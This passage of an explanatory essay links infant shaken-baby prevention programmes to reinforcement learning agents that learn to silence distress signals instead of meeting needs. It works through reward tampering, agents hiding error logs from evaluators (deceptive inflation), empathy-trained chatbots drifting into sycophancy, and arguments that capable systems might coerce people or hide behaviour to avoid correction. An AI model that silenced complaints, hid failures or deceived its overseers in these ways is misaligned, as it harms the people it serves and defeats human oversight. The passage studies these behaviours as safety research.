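where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates of injury without and with the programme. A trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the usual rate is 30 per 100,000, a trial needs about 157,000 babies in each group to detect a halving and about 1.2 million to detect a reduction of a fifth. To detect a reduction of 10%, it would need about 5 million. Assigning whole hospitals instead of individual parents pushes the numbers higher still.

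State records cover enough babies to detect a large effect, but yearly rates vary a lot by chance. North Carolina has about 120,000 births a year, so a rate of 34 per 100,000 is about 41 cases. If the underlying rate stayed constant, the yearly rate would fall between roughly 24 and 44 in nineteen years out of twenty. The actual rate ranged from 25.0 to 44.9 between 2000 and 2011, so most of the variation may have been due to chance.

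The counts also depend on a disputed diagnosis. Cuellar (2024), in *Statistical Issues in the Diagnosis of Shaken Baby Syndrome/Abusive Head Trauma*, stresses that researchers have no independently verified cases to check the diagnosis against. ARC West (2025), an English health research group, applied existing definitions to the same health records for a large group of British infants and got rates from 9 to 49 per 100,000 a year, depending on the definition.

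This will make ICON hard to judge. University Hospitals Bristol and Weston's *Evaluating ICON* describes a £340,641 study of whether abusive head trauma is less common in areas that offer the programme. According to ARC West's *Evaluating ICON Privacy Notice* (2022), the researchers planned to use records from 2016 to 2021, a period that includes the first pandemic lockdowns. The university's *Evaluation of ICON to prevent instances of Abusive Head Trauma* lists the project as finished. The team has published its interviews with parents and staff, but by December 2026 it had apparently not published a comparison of injury rates.

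ICON (2026) nonetheless announced that its messages were "making a real difference for new families". The announcement relied on interviews with 28 parents, who found the programme reassuring and useful. This benefited them, but parents in Pennsylvania were just as positive.

### Why better knowledge may not prevent injuries

People who shake a baby in a rage may do so despite knowing that it is dangerous. In Osaka, mothers who had not been shown the video scored 93 out of 100 on knowledge of the dangers of shaking, and Seattle's control group scored 83.5. The programmes have changed parents' knowledge much more than their frustration or self-control, though these may be what matters in the moment.

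The lessons may also miss many of the people who shake babies, because mothers receive most of the teaching and men cause most of the serious injuries. Staff who deliver ICON told Brose and colleagues that fathers seldom attend appointments and that they rely on mothers to pass the messages on. In North Carolina, only 27% of parents had shown the PURPLE video to anyone else. But failure to reach fathers can't be the whole explanation, because fathers signed 70% of the statements in Pennsylvania. The programme there could still have missed boyfriends who moved in months after the birth.

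Alternatively, the programmes may work on the parents who are easiest to persuade. A film might stop many of those who would shake a baby fairly mildly without affecting the few who cause severe injuries, in which case the Osaka and Pennsylvania figures could both be right. The figures would also be consistent if the film had mainly changed what mothers were willing to write on a form.

A campaign could also make doctors quicker to suspect abuse, and the extra diagnoses could hide a real fall in injuries. This explanation is less convincing for North Carolina, where the training was mainly for staff who teach new parents, not those who diagnose head injuries.

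To separate these explanations, researchers would have to question fathers and other carers as well as mothers, at three months instead of one, and get similar response rates from both groups. They would also have to ask what each person did the last time the baby would not stop crying. If the programme works as intended, more people should report that they put the baby down, left the room and came back.

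## The choice between helping and silencing as a reinforcement learning problem

Most caregivers know that shaking a baby is dangerous, and most love the baby. A reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error to increase its reward, is guided only by that reward. If the reward depends on a distress signal, we can use simple arithmetic to work out when the agent will meet the need and when it will silence the signal.

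### A single choice

The model below is an illustration, and its numbers are made up. An agent receives a distress signal and can either help or silence. If the signal stays on, the agent loses 10 points of reward. Helping costs 3 points and has a 60% chance of ending the need, and the signal with it. Silencing costs 1 point and has a 90% chance of ending the signal, but does nothing about the need. The expected rewards are

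helping: −3 − 0.4 × 10 = −7

silencing: −1 − 0.1 × 10 = −2.

An agent that maximises its reward will therefore silence the signal. Helping often fails, but the agent would choose silencing even if helping always worked, because helping would still lose it 3 points and silencing would lose it fewer on average.

The designer presumably cares about the need and would want to subtract 10 points whenever it goes unmet, whether or not there is a signal. By that standard, helping is still worth −7, because here the need and the signal end together. Doing nothing is worth −10. Silencing is worth −11, since the need is certain to remain and the action itself carries a 1-point penalty. Silencing therefore earns the agent the most reward but is the worst of the three actions for whoever sent the signal.

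A larger penalty for the signal favours whichever action stops it more reliably, which in this model is silencing. If a designer tried to fix the problem by raising the penalty from 10 points to 100, helping would earn −43 and silencing −11, so the gap would grow from 5 points to 32. If the two actions' chances of stopping the signal were swapped, helping would earn more even at a penalty of 10 (−4 against −5). Inconsolable crying is the worst case, since helping almost never stops it. With no chance of success, helping earns −13, less than doing nothing, while silencing still earns −2.

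### The same choice over time

An unmet need often persists after an attempt to hide it, so an agent that considers future rewards may have a reason to help that is absent when it makes only a single choice. In reinforcement learning, a discount factor, *g*, between 0 and 1 sets how much future rewards count. A reward one period from now counts *g* times as much as the same reward today. At *g* = 0.9, a loss of 10 points next period counts as a loss of 9 now, and a loss of 10 the period after that counts as 8.1.

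Suppose the agent keeps helping until it succeeds. It expects to lose 7 points in the first period, and with probability 0.4 it then faces the same situation again. The value of helping, *H*, therefore satisfies *H* = −7 + 0.4*gH*, which gives

*H* = −7 / (1 − 0.4*g*).

The value of silencing depends on how long the silence lasts. If the need brings the signal back every period, the agent loses 2 points each time, forever, and silencing is worth −2 / (1 − *g*). Helping is better once *g* exceeds about 0.81, which roughly means looking five periods ahead. If a silenced signal never returns, the agent has to try again only when silencing fails, so silencing is worth −2 / (1 − 0.1*g*), which is better than helping at every *g*.

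| *g* | Helping | Silencing, if the signal returns every period | Silencing, if the silence lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| 0.5 | −8.8 | −4.0 | −2.1 |
| 0.8 | −10.3 | −10.0 | −2.2 |
| 0.9 | −10.9 | −20.0 | −2.2 |
| 0.95 | −11.3 | −40.0 | −2.2 |

Most real cases lie between these extremes. Even an agent that weighed the distant future almost as heavily as the present would help only if a silenced signal came back more than about 81% of the time. (It is a coincidence that this is so close to the other threshold.)

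A far-sighted agent therefore avoids silencing the sender only if the silence would wear off. A hungry baby with a dummy will cry again within the hour, so the agent would learn to fetch the milk. But a customer who has given up doesn't write again, and a baby with a brain injury may not be able to cry. In this model, an action scores higher the more thoroughly it destroys the sender's ability to signal. At *g* = 0.9, the agent loses 2.2 points by causing lasting silence, while the true loss, counting 10 points for every period in which the need goes unmet, is about 101.

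### Rewarding each relief

The agent described so far loses points while the signal is on. A company might instead reward success by giving its chatbot 10 points each time an upset customer calms down. If each action's point deduction and probability of success stay the same, one attempt at helping earns 3 points on average and one attempt at silencing earns 8.

Over time, rewarding relief is much worse than the penalty. Once the agent has met the need, there is no more distress to relieve and no more reward to earn. If a silenced signal returns every period, the agent can collect its 8 points each time by silencing it again. The signal's return was the only thing that made helping worthwhile under the penalty, but here it is the strongest reason not to help. At *g* = 0.9, helping is worth 4.7 points and silencing is worth 80.

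In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that this problem can arise more generally. A calm customer is useful mainly as a step towards a solved problem, but it is easy to reward calm for its own sake. Their example has three states. The agent starts in an ordinary state, which gives no reward and which it has only a small chance of leaving in any period. It then moves to a stepping stone, where it loses 1 point, and then to a goal, where it receives a large reward, before returning to the start.

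Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points and the chance of leaving the ordinary state is 1% per period. A round trip takes 102 periods on average and earns 99 points, or just under 1 point per period. If the designer mistakenly gives the stepping stone a reward of 5, an agent that stops there collects 5 points every period, while round trips would earn it only about 1. So it stays on the stepping stone forever, and its true reward is −1 per period, the lowest possible.

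Marklund and colleagues define the mistake precisely. Let *r* be the true reward of a state and *V* its value, meaning the future reward that a perfect agent could expect from that state onwards, compared with its long-run average. A proxy treats means as ends to degree *β* if, apart from a change of scale and an added constant, it equals

(1 − *β*)*r* + *βV*,

with *β* greater than 0 and at most 1. They prove that in the three-state example, however small *β* is, an agent that maximises the proxy ends up stuck on the stepping stone if the goal's reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the ordinary state is small enough.

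Designers who learn the reward from human choices can make this mistake without noticing. A rater who compares two unfinished chats may well prefer the one in which the customer has calmed down, because calm customers are easier to help. The rater is sensibly judging what is likely to happen next, but the usual method treats the choice as a judgement about what has already been achieved. If raters always reasoned this way, and the method had unlimited data comparing single steps across all states, it would learn each state's value instead of its reward.

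The theorem about the stepping stone covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever an agent can rarely reach the states that matter but can easily return to promising ones. They describe a hypothetical AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often begins by asking the patient to resist a compulsion for a minute or so, then builds up to longer periods. A therapist rewarded for each short success could keep producing them without moving on to longer periods, so the patient would never be cured and leave. A real but harmless case occurred in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent trained on human feedback climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there instead of fetching the key.

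### Where silencing fits among kinds of reward tampering

An agent can also increase its reward by interfering with the process that produces it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study when this pays by drawing causal influence diagrams. Squares in these diagrams stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else, and arrows run from causes to effects. An event can be a means to more reward only if it lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. The model above, somewhat simplified, has two such paths:

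helping → need → signal → reward

silencing → signal → reward.

The designer hopes that the agent will use the upper path, but the lower one also leads to the reward. A diagram like this can prove that an incentive is absent if there is no path, but a path doesn't prove that an incentive is present, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. We therefore needed the numbers to show that the agent gains by silencing distress signals.

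Everitt and colleagues distinguish between tampering with the reward function, the program that turns observations into a reward, and tampering with the observations it receives. They illustrate reward function tampering with a computer game in which the agent is supposed to push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. The reward function initially favours rocks by mistake, and a user corrects it if the agent walks past. The agent can also change the reward function by standing on certain tiles. To earn the most reward, it makes rocks and diamonds both count, and then collects both.

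Their examples of tampering with the input include a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug makes the car appear to have reached its destination, so it stops driving. The program that calculates the reward still works as written, but its input no longer reflects where the car is.

An agent may also influence the people whose feedback trains the reward function. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, describe this as feedback tampering, in which the agent manipulates a person into giving more positive feedback. Everitt and colleagues count it as a way of tampering with the reward function, because the feedback determines what that function becomes.

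Most silencing is tampering with the input to the reward function. If the telephone company's chatbot loses a point for every complaint, it can hide the complaint form, and the complaints that reach the reward function will no longer reflect how many customers the company has overcharged. Rewriting the program that subtracts the points would be tampering with the reward function. Talking a customer out of complaining is harder to classify, because the classification depends on what the company does with complaints. If the company only counts them, the customer is in effect a sensor, and the chatbot has tampered with the input. If the company uses customers' ratings to train a reward model, the same conversation is feedback tampering.

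Getting out of earshot is a borderline case of tampering. Everitt and colleagues allow for some ordinary variation in what an agent observes, such as when it turns its head, and count a change as tampering only if the agent goes beyond what the designer intended. A robot nanny might be within those limits if it went into the garden for a minute, but would exceed them if it stayed there all evening.

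The diagrams also help to explain why a chatbot may have less reason than a parent to leave a signal alone. An agent that uses the same observations for its work as for its reward loses something by corrupting them. A father who sedates his daughter can no longer tell from her crying when she is hungry, which will make the rest of his evening harder. A chatbot that never reads the complaints loses nothing when they stop. Everitt and colleagues note that the incentive to tamper is stronger when the agent and the reward function have separate sources of information. (They also propose agent designs that remove some of the harmful paths, and *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) adapts one of the ideas for practical use.)

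An agent can do all this without intending to deceive anyone. Kenton and colleagues define deception by its effects. An agent deceives a person when the person takes something as a sign that a claim is true, the claim is false, and the person responds in a way that benefits the agent and would have been appropriate if the claim were true. By this definition, the chatbot deceives the customer if she stops pursuing her money because it promised a refund that isn't coming. The benefit can be just a higher reward. Requiring a benefit separates deception from honest mistakes that gain the agent nothing. Kenton and colleagues also count withholding a signal, so a chatbot that keeps quiet about a billing error may be deceiving the customer.

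### Evaluators who see only part of what happens

An agent trained on human feedback doesn't need to tamper with the reward process if the people giving the feedback can't see what it has done. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this kind of training mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They keep the usual formula for the chance that an evaluator prefers one outcome to another, but replace each outcome's true value with the value the evaluator expects after seeing part of it. With enough feedback, training then favours the behaviour that looks best to the evaluator.

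In the paper's main example, an agent installs software on a user's computer. It first installs graphics drivers, which are worth 1 point to the user. It can stop there or go on to install CUDA, which adds 10 points if the installation works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The evaluator sees only a log. The agent can let the log record any failure, or add a short instruction that discards error messages. The user would rather know about a failure, so a hidden failure subtracts an extra *r* points.

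A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers. Suppose an evaluator who sees this log thinks there is a probability *s* that the agent has hidden a failure. The evaluator then values the outcome at 1 − *s*(5 + *r*) on average, compared with −4 for a failure that appears in the log. Hiding errors therefore looks better whenever

*s* < 5 / (5 + *r*).

If *r* is 1, hiding errors benefits the agent unless the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a log with no errors omits a failure, and few people are that suspicious.

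The table shows the average values when *r* is 1, the installation has an even chance of working, and the evaluator thinks a quiet log is as likely as not to hide a failure.

| | True value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Install CUDA and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Logging the errors is the best policy, but hiding them looks better to the evaluator. When Lang and colleagues ran this case with a simulated evaluator, the trained agent hid the errors. An error message is a distress signal, so hiding it is silencing, though here the agent sets this up before it knows whether anything will go wrong.

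This behaviour is called deceptive inflation. The overestimation error of an outcome is the amount by which the evaluator's estimate exceeds the true value, or zero if the estimate isn't too high. A policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, shows deceptive inflation relative to another policy if it has a larger average overestimation error and looks better to the evaluator. In the table, hiding errors has an average overestimation error of 1.5 points, and logging them has none.

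A more suspicious evaluator can cause a different problem. Suppose the installation has only a 10% chance of working, so the agent should stop after the drivers, but the evaluator is 90% sure that a quiet log conceals a failure. The trained agent attempts the installation anyway and logs the likely failure, because the evaluator rates a logged failure above a quiet log. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, in which an agent gives up true value to keep the evaluator from underestimating it. They prove that a policy that looks best to the evaluator but isn't truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best. The proof assumes that each situation always produces the same observation.

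*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) traces the problem to a mismatch between the reward model's input and what the evaluator saw. The reward model may be trained on the full record, including the instruction that discarded the error messages, paired with a good rating from an evaluator who never saw that instruction. It can then learn to score the instruction highly.

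Seeing everything that has happened so far may not be enough either. *RLHS* (2025) argues that training on human feedback goes wrong more generally when people are very uncertain, including about the future. The rater who read the chat about the double charge faced that uncertainty.

Even an assistant with exactly the same goals as its user must sometimes reduce what the user can observe to get the best result, as Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. One reason is that some people make worse decisions with complete information. For instance, a user might miss the one warning that matters unless the assistant hides forty trivial ones. Emmons and colleagues also show that a user who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs, though less certain ones. In the software example, the user doesn't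 know the policy, and hiding the errors makes the user worse off.

### What the proofs assume about the agent

These results depend on how well the agent maximises its reward, and don't require it to wish anyone harm or know that it is silencing a signal. In the worked model, the agent knows every cost and probability and always picks the better action. Lang and colleagues assume unlimited feedback from evaluators who weigh probabilities in a regular way, which they admit is unrealistic for people. They also leave out agents that report on their own results, such as a chatbot that tells a customer her refund is on its way. Everitt and colleagues examine what would help an agent get more reward, which matters mainly for agents capable enough to use it. They don't consider goals that an agent might develop apart from its reward. The results therefore describe where successful training would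 lead, and experiments are needed to find out whether a particular AI system gets there.

Intelligence alone is not enough for an agent to work out that silencing isn't what its designer wanted. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved that without some assumption about how the observed reward can go wrong, no agent can be sure of doing much better than the worst. They imagined a house robot that gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. The robot might suspect that this reward is false, but if it has no other information, the reward for baking cakes could just as easily be the false one. Even an agent designed to seek the true reward, and to treat the observed reward only as evidence of it, can fail almost completely. In the worked model, quiet after helping and quiet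 after silencing are the same observation, so no amount of experience with the reward would teach the agent which of them left the need unmet, and it would have to learn about the need in some other way.

A poor learner may also do worse than the arithmetic predicts. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for reaching the goal, each agent had three artificial "needs" to see new views, pick things up and open doors. The needs grew slowly, and the agent gained reward when they fell and lost it when they rose. Because of these losses, an agent could never gain more than 0.75 points in total from its needs, so it could not collect relief endlessly in the way described earlier.

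Metoyer then gave the agents an extra action that reset all three needs to zero without any key or door. This reset amounts to silencing, but the best policy was still to do the task. On all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked for each task, an agent could earn at least 1.46 points by resetting its needs once or twice and going to the goal, about twice the most it could earn without reaching the goal. Yet only 2 of 80 training runs learned the task when the reset was available, compared with 71 of 80 when it wasn't. In a second task, 0 of 20 runs learned it with the reset and 20 of 20 without. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports a similar drop, from 20 of 20 runs to 4 of 20.

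These agents behaved almost at random rather than like addicts, and in some settings they used the reset less often than an agent choosing actions by chance. The reset still kept their needs low, so they had little to gain from the partial progress, such as picking up the key, that would normally have led them to the goal. When Metoyer deducted 0.1 points for each reset, all 20 runs learned the task, but only three did when the deduction was 0.01.

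In the worked model, a patient agent should help if the signal keeps coming back. Metoyer's result suggests that the agent might never learn to do so if silencing is available from the start, because silencing takes little effort and removes the discomfort that would have pushed it to learn how to help. The agents in the experiment were small networks trained from scratch, whereas a modern chatbot has already learned a great deal about refunds before this kind of training begins. Still, checking that helping earns the most reward does not establish that the agent will learn to do it.

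## Proposals to make AI averse to human distress

Several researchers want to make AI systems averse to people's distress, because a system without that aversion has no reason of its own to stop when it is hurting somebody. The obvious method is to take away reward while people show distress, but this also rewards the system for silencing them. The proposals differ mainly in whether the reward depends on what people report, how they seem to feel during a conversation, the state they are really in, or what the system believes about them. A useful test of each proposal is what the system would gain if the distress signal stopped while the person still needed help.

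### Rewards based on what people report

Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton want AI systems to learn less from people's opinions and more from consequences (*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, 2025). In training on human feedback, a rater usually judges an answer before anybody has acted on it. Silver and Sutton propose "grounded" rewards, which depend on what happens afterwards. For example, a health assistant that recommends a headache medicine might earn more reward the less pain the user later reports.

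This would fix one weakness of human feedback. The rater who read the chat about the double charge couldn't tell whether the refund arrived, but the customer could say if someone asked her a week later. But a report of pain is still only a signal. If the assistant recommended a strong sedative, the user would probably report less pain whatever was causing the headache. Combining several measurements would help less than one might expect. Silver and Sutton suggest measuring resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity for a health assistant, but a sedated user may well have a slower pulse and sleep longer, so only the activity score would clearly get worse.

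Silver and Sutton propose letting users adjust the reward. A neural network would set how much each measurement counts, and users' satisfaction would train that network. If a user complained of feeling groggy, the network would give more weight to activity. They argue that people could correct a bad reward this way before it did much damage. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips uses up the Earth's resources, but they say signs of human concern would change the AI's reward long before then. They add that there is no guarantee of perfect alignment.

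The correction depends on complaints, so it works only while the people affected can still complain and still think it worthwhile. The groggy user will probably complain, but a customer who has given up on her refund won't send the feedback needed to change the network. User feedback therefore protects best against silencing that wears off, which a far-sighted agent in the worked model already had less incentive to use.

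### Byrnes's objection and the replies

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, responded within weeks in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). In a podcast, Silver had described a system that understands people's "distress signals and their happiness signals" and changes course when it causes distress. Byrnes objects that such a system could also score well by coercing or altering people so that they send fewer distress signals. Other measurements have the same weakness. A system rewarded for the steps on a user's fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for the user's sleep could drug them.

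Byrnes doesn't think that adjustable rewards solve this. He imagines a network that chooses how to weight a hundred measurements. If a powerful system would behave dangerously under every possible weighting, choosing the weights more cleverly won't help. The argument is valid, but it depends on the premise that every weighting would be dangerous. Byrnes shows by example that a system could game each measurement, but he doesn't show that it could game every combination. Still, the burden of proof seems to lie with whoever wants to build the system, and Silver said that he didn't claim to have the answers.

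The objection concerns future systems that learn almost everything from reward. Byrnes thinks present chatbots are kind mostly because they learned to imitate human writing, and that this kindness is some evidence of good behaviour. He also accepts that developers today can usually correct a misbehaving system by switching it off, changing the reward and training it again. He expects this to fail once a system plans well enough to foresee the correction and hide what it is doing.

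One reader of Byrnes's post replied that ordinary human feedback would prevent the cruder cases. While a system is still forming its values, it is too weak to force anyone to praise it, and people would mark it down for trying, so it would learn that coercion is bad. Byrnes answered that a chess program learns early on that losing its queen is bad, but a good program still discovers that giving up the queen sometimes wins the game. Byrnes's argument is stronger for Silver and Sutton's agents, because they would go on learning throughout their lives. The reader's argument has more force for a system that stops learning before its release.

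Another reader thought companies would have to solve the problem anyway, since a system that games its reward would produce research papers and software that only looked good. Byrnes replied that people can withhold the reward until they are sure the work is good. He imagined giving an AI $100,000 and rewarding it only if its owner could later withdraw a billion dollars, and then only after a year of checking for foul play. Such an AI could be very profitable without caring about anybody, until it could seize the reward for itself.

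A system may also fail to adopt a way of silencing distress signals that would be rewarded. Many people avoid addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted, even though the drugs would be rewarding. Byrnes points out that a learning system can likewise value something other than its reward. An assistant that had come to value curing headaches might judge sedation to be a bad plan, but this protection could disappear the first time it sedated someone by accident and received the reward.

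### Chatbots trained on a user's feelings

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese company Tencent, have already trained a chatbot on how a simulated user feels. In *RLVER*, a second language model played people in need of support in 500 scenarios, including academic stress and quarrels with others. Each simulated user had a personality, a history, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply from the chatbot, this second model reasoned about how the user would feel and updated an emotion score between 0 and 100. The chatbot's reward was the final score divided by 100. The chatbot was instructed to improve its friend's mood or bring the two of them closer.

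The chatbot was Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model. Its average score on a test with the same kind of simulated user rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the scores of the best commercial models of the time. The share of conversations that ended with the user in a very bad mood fell from 76% to 9%, and the model became only slightly worse at mathematics.

The way the chatbot improved is more worrying. Praise and expressions of deep empathy became much more common, while advice and analysis of the user's problem stayed rare. Wang and colleagues welcome this as a move from "shallow solutions to genuine empathy", and describe advice and analysis as low-effort shortcuts that the reward kept the chatbot from exploiting. That may be right for somebody who wants to talk about a bereavement, because feeling understood is a large part of what they need. But the customer whom the telephone company charged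 twice needs advice and analysis, and offering her sympathy instead would be the low-effort shortcut.

*RLVER* does poorly outside emotional support when judged by what the system gains from silencing distress. The conversation lasts at most ten turns and nothing happens afterwards, so a simulated customer who believed a false promise of a refund would leave as happy as one who was going to get the money. The simulator considers whether a reply serves the user's goal, which should catch an obvious brush-off. The researchers call the score "verifiable" because the simulator derives it through set steps of reasoning, but nobody checks it against a real person's condition. They also found that the chatbot hadn't earned its score just by writing longer replies, which rules out only one kind of reward hacking.

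Wang and colleagues repeated the training with simulated users who were harder to please and more guarded about their feelings and needs. The best version of the chatbot scored 66.4 on the original test, down from 79.2, and a version that didn't reason before replying scored only 19.8. It also became worse at offering solutions, perhaps because few conversations got far enough for a solution to be welcome. Because the users were both more demanding and more guarded, the result can't isolate the effect of hiding one's needs. But it suggests that a system trained on people's feelings may learn least from people who don't show them.

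### The successors to *RLVER*

Later researchers have tried to reward something closer to the user's needs. *MICA* (2026) represents a simulated user's need for empathy as a point in three dimensions, with the origin standing for complete satisfaction. The chatbot earns reward when a reply moves the user towards the origin. This resembles the reward for relief that favoured silencing so strongly in the worked model, but it can avoid that problem if the chatbot also loses reward when the distance grows. Suppose the distance goes from 10 to 4, up to 7 and down to 2. The rewards are 6, −3 and 5, which add up to 8, the overall fall from 10 to 2. A chatbot would therefore gain nothing by upsetting users in order to soothe them again.

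The method still requires someone to measure the distance. In a simulation, the designer can specify what a fictional user needs and have a program track it. There is no such record for a real customer, and a program that estimated her needs from her messages would again depend on the distress signal.

In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) object that earlier methods reward the same things throughout a conversation. A person may want reassurance at first, then understanding, and finally help with next steps. Their system, CARE, writes new criteria for each turn, and another model uses these to score the chatbot's reply. The criteria cover understanding the user, acknowledging their feelings and strengthening their ability to act. Huang and colleagues trained the part that writes the criteria on about 2,800 pairs of replies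 that people had compared.

They also retested *RLVER* with three newer models as judges. SentientBench is the test on which *RLVER* first did so well, and EMPA is a separate test of empathy. The table compares the model before this training, *RLVER*, and a version of *RLVER* that uses CARE's criteria as its reward.

| Test and judge | Before training | *RLVER* | With CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentientBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 | 46.5 | 91.4 |
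| SentientBench, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.6 | 53.1 | 98.9 |
| SentientBench, GPT-5.5 | 31.9 | 65.0 | 96.5 |
| EMPA, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.4 | 26.1 | 95.8 |
| EMPA, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 16.0 | 14.7 | 83.5 |
| EMPA, GPT-5.5 | 23.0 | 19.2 | 38.4 |

*RLVER* kept a good part of its gain on the first test, but on EMPA two of the three judges rated it no better than the untrained model. Apparently, much of what it had learned was how to please one kind of simulated user. CARE did better everywhere, though its EMPA score ranged from 38 to 96 depending on the judge. The highest score came from a judge in the same model family as the one that had scored CARE's replies in training. CARE rewards the chatbot for helping people to act, which *RLVER* barely did. However, it scores only what the chatbot writes, so a well-phrased promise of a refund could still earn full marks.

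Training a chatbot on users' feelings can also lead it to treat everyone the way only some users prefer. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) describes chatbots trained with different shares of simulated users who secretly wanted validation. When training included such users, the chatbot also became more willing to endorse users who had come to reflect on a problem or analyse it. Its endorsement of them in the training conversations rose from 0.71 to 0.92, out of a maximum of 1. Without validation-seekers, endorsement hardly changed. The chatbot could seldom tell from an opening message what a user wanted, and it rarely tried challenging anyone, so the reward gave it little reason to stop agreeing.

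The effect was nearly as large (0.184 against 0.208, according to one judge) when the researchers instead rewarded the chatbot with another model's rating of the whole conversation, which didn't mention agreement or use the emotion score. The rating model could still detect how pleased the user sounded, and its ratings followed the emotion score closely. Removing a distress signal from the reward may therefore achieve little if its replacement can still detect the distress.

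*AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) makes the related complaint that standard training treats reducing distress and being useful as the same thing. It proposes to separate them by penalising a chatbot for echoing the user's emotions. A program rates how similar the emotional tone of the reply is to that of the user's message, and the chatbot loses

0.1 × (similarity − 0.3)

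whenever the similarity exceeds 0.3. A reply with a similarity of 0.8 would lose 0.05 points. The numbers are a theoretical starting point, and the penalty seems poorly aimed at silencing. A calm, cheerful lie to a furious customer has a very different tone from her message and would cost the chatbot nothing.

### Agents with coupled internal states

In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man removed the distress signal. Their simulated agents each had to keep an internal state, comparable to an energy level, within healthy limits. In one condition, an agent could observe its partner's state. In another, the partner's state directly affected the agent's own, so the agent was worse off whenever its partner was. Across three simple environments, agents learned to help when their states were coupled in this way, but not when they could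 only observe a partner's state.

The coupling resembles personal distress more than empathic concern, since the agent helps in order to restore its own condition. It still passes the test because the agent responds to its partner's state rather than to an expression of that state, so it would gain nothing by stopping the partner from crying out.

The simulation could provide this connection only because the experimenters had access to every agent's internal state. Nobody can connect a chatbot to a customer's missing money or a baby's hunger in the same way. A designer would have to use a sensor, a questionnaire or a bank record, and the system could interfere with any of these. Altering a bank record is much harder than persuading a customer, so a designer can at least choose a better connection. An agent able to change its own workings could also cut the connection.

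### Rewards that depend on what the system believes

Byrnes's own research starts from the observation that people can feel bad about suffering they neither see nor hear. He calls a reward function "behaviourist" if it depends only on what a system does and what happens in the outside world. Almost all current reward functions are behaviourist. Byrnes argues that they teach the wrong lesson, because punishing a system for lying looks exactly like punishing it for getting caught. The same argument applies to distress, since a system that loses reward when people complain can't tell whether its designer dislikes the harm or the complaint.

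Byrnes thinks the human brain's reward system is different because it also depends on what a person is thinking. For example, people who see a large spider and then close their eyes still feel uneasy, because they know it is nearby. If only the sight were unpleasant, they would learn to deal with spiders by closing their eyes. Byrnes suggests that part of the brain learns which thoughts tend to accompany the sight of a spider and triggers the bad feeling whenever those thoughts occur. In the same way, people feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away and silent.

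An AI system with a reward of this kind would have a reason not to silence anyone knowingly. If the agent in the worked model lost points for believing that the need remained, rather than for receiving the signal, it would do better by helping than by silencing. It might refuse to silence someone even if it could make itself forget afterwards, because the thought of doing so would be unpleasant when it chose. A reader commenting on his post described two buttons that each make a rabbit disappear, one painfully and one not, and then erase the memory of it. Most people would press the painless one.

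Making an AI averse to human distress would be hard. A reward function has to be computer code, and Byrnes says nobody knows how the brain's version works. The AI forms its own concepts, so the code would have to detect when it believes that somebody is suffering, and keep detecting this as those concepts change. The AI might also sympathize with the wrong things, such as other AIs instead of people. Even with the right drives, a designer would have to set their strengths. Byrnes notes that people with an innate drive at either extreme tend to have serious psychological problems, and he can't say in advance what strength between the extremes would be right.

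A system punished for a belief also has a reason to avoid the belief. It could stop looking for evidence of suffering, or come to think about suffering in a form that the reward function doesn't recognise. Byrnes accepts that something similar happens in people, citing compassion fatigue, in which people shut others out because feeling for them is too hard. If an agent could talk itself out of believing in a need as easily and reliably as it could silence the signal, its incentives would be as bad as before. Byrnes thinks it premature to call this unsolvable, since human brains seem to manage well enough. He doesn't claim to have a solution, and the proposal is best regarded as a research programme.

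### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, made a similar appeal to human nature at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. Hinton expects AI to become more intelligent than people and doubts that people could keep it submissive. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He therefore wants developers to give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would still care about people once it was more powerful than them. He admitted he didn't know how to do this.

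Hinton's idea has critics, among them the philosopher Paul Thagard and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who argued at the same conference for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Babies have little of either. A baby's crying can make its mother get up at night, but it can't make her cancel a vaccination. A good mother holds the baby still and lets it be upset for a minute. This makes the analogy a poor model for human control of AI, but it also shows that Hinton is asking for something better than an aversion to distress, since a system that aimed only to prevent crying would skip the vaccination.

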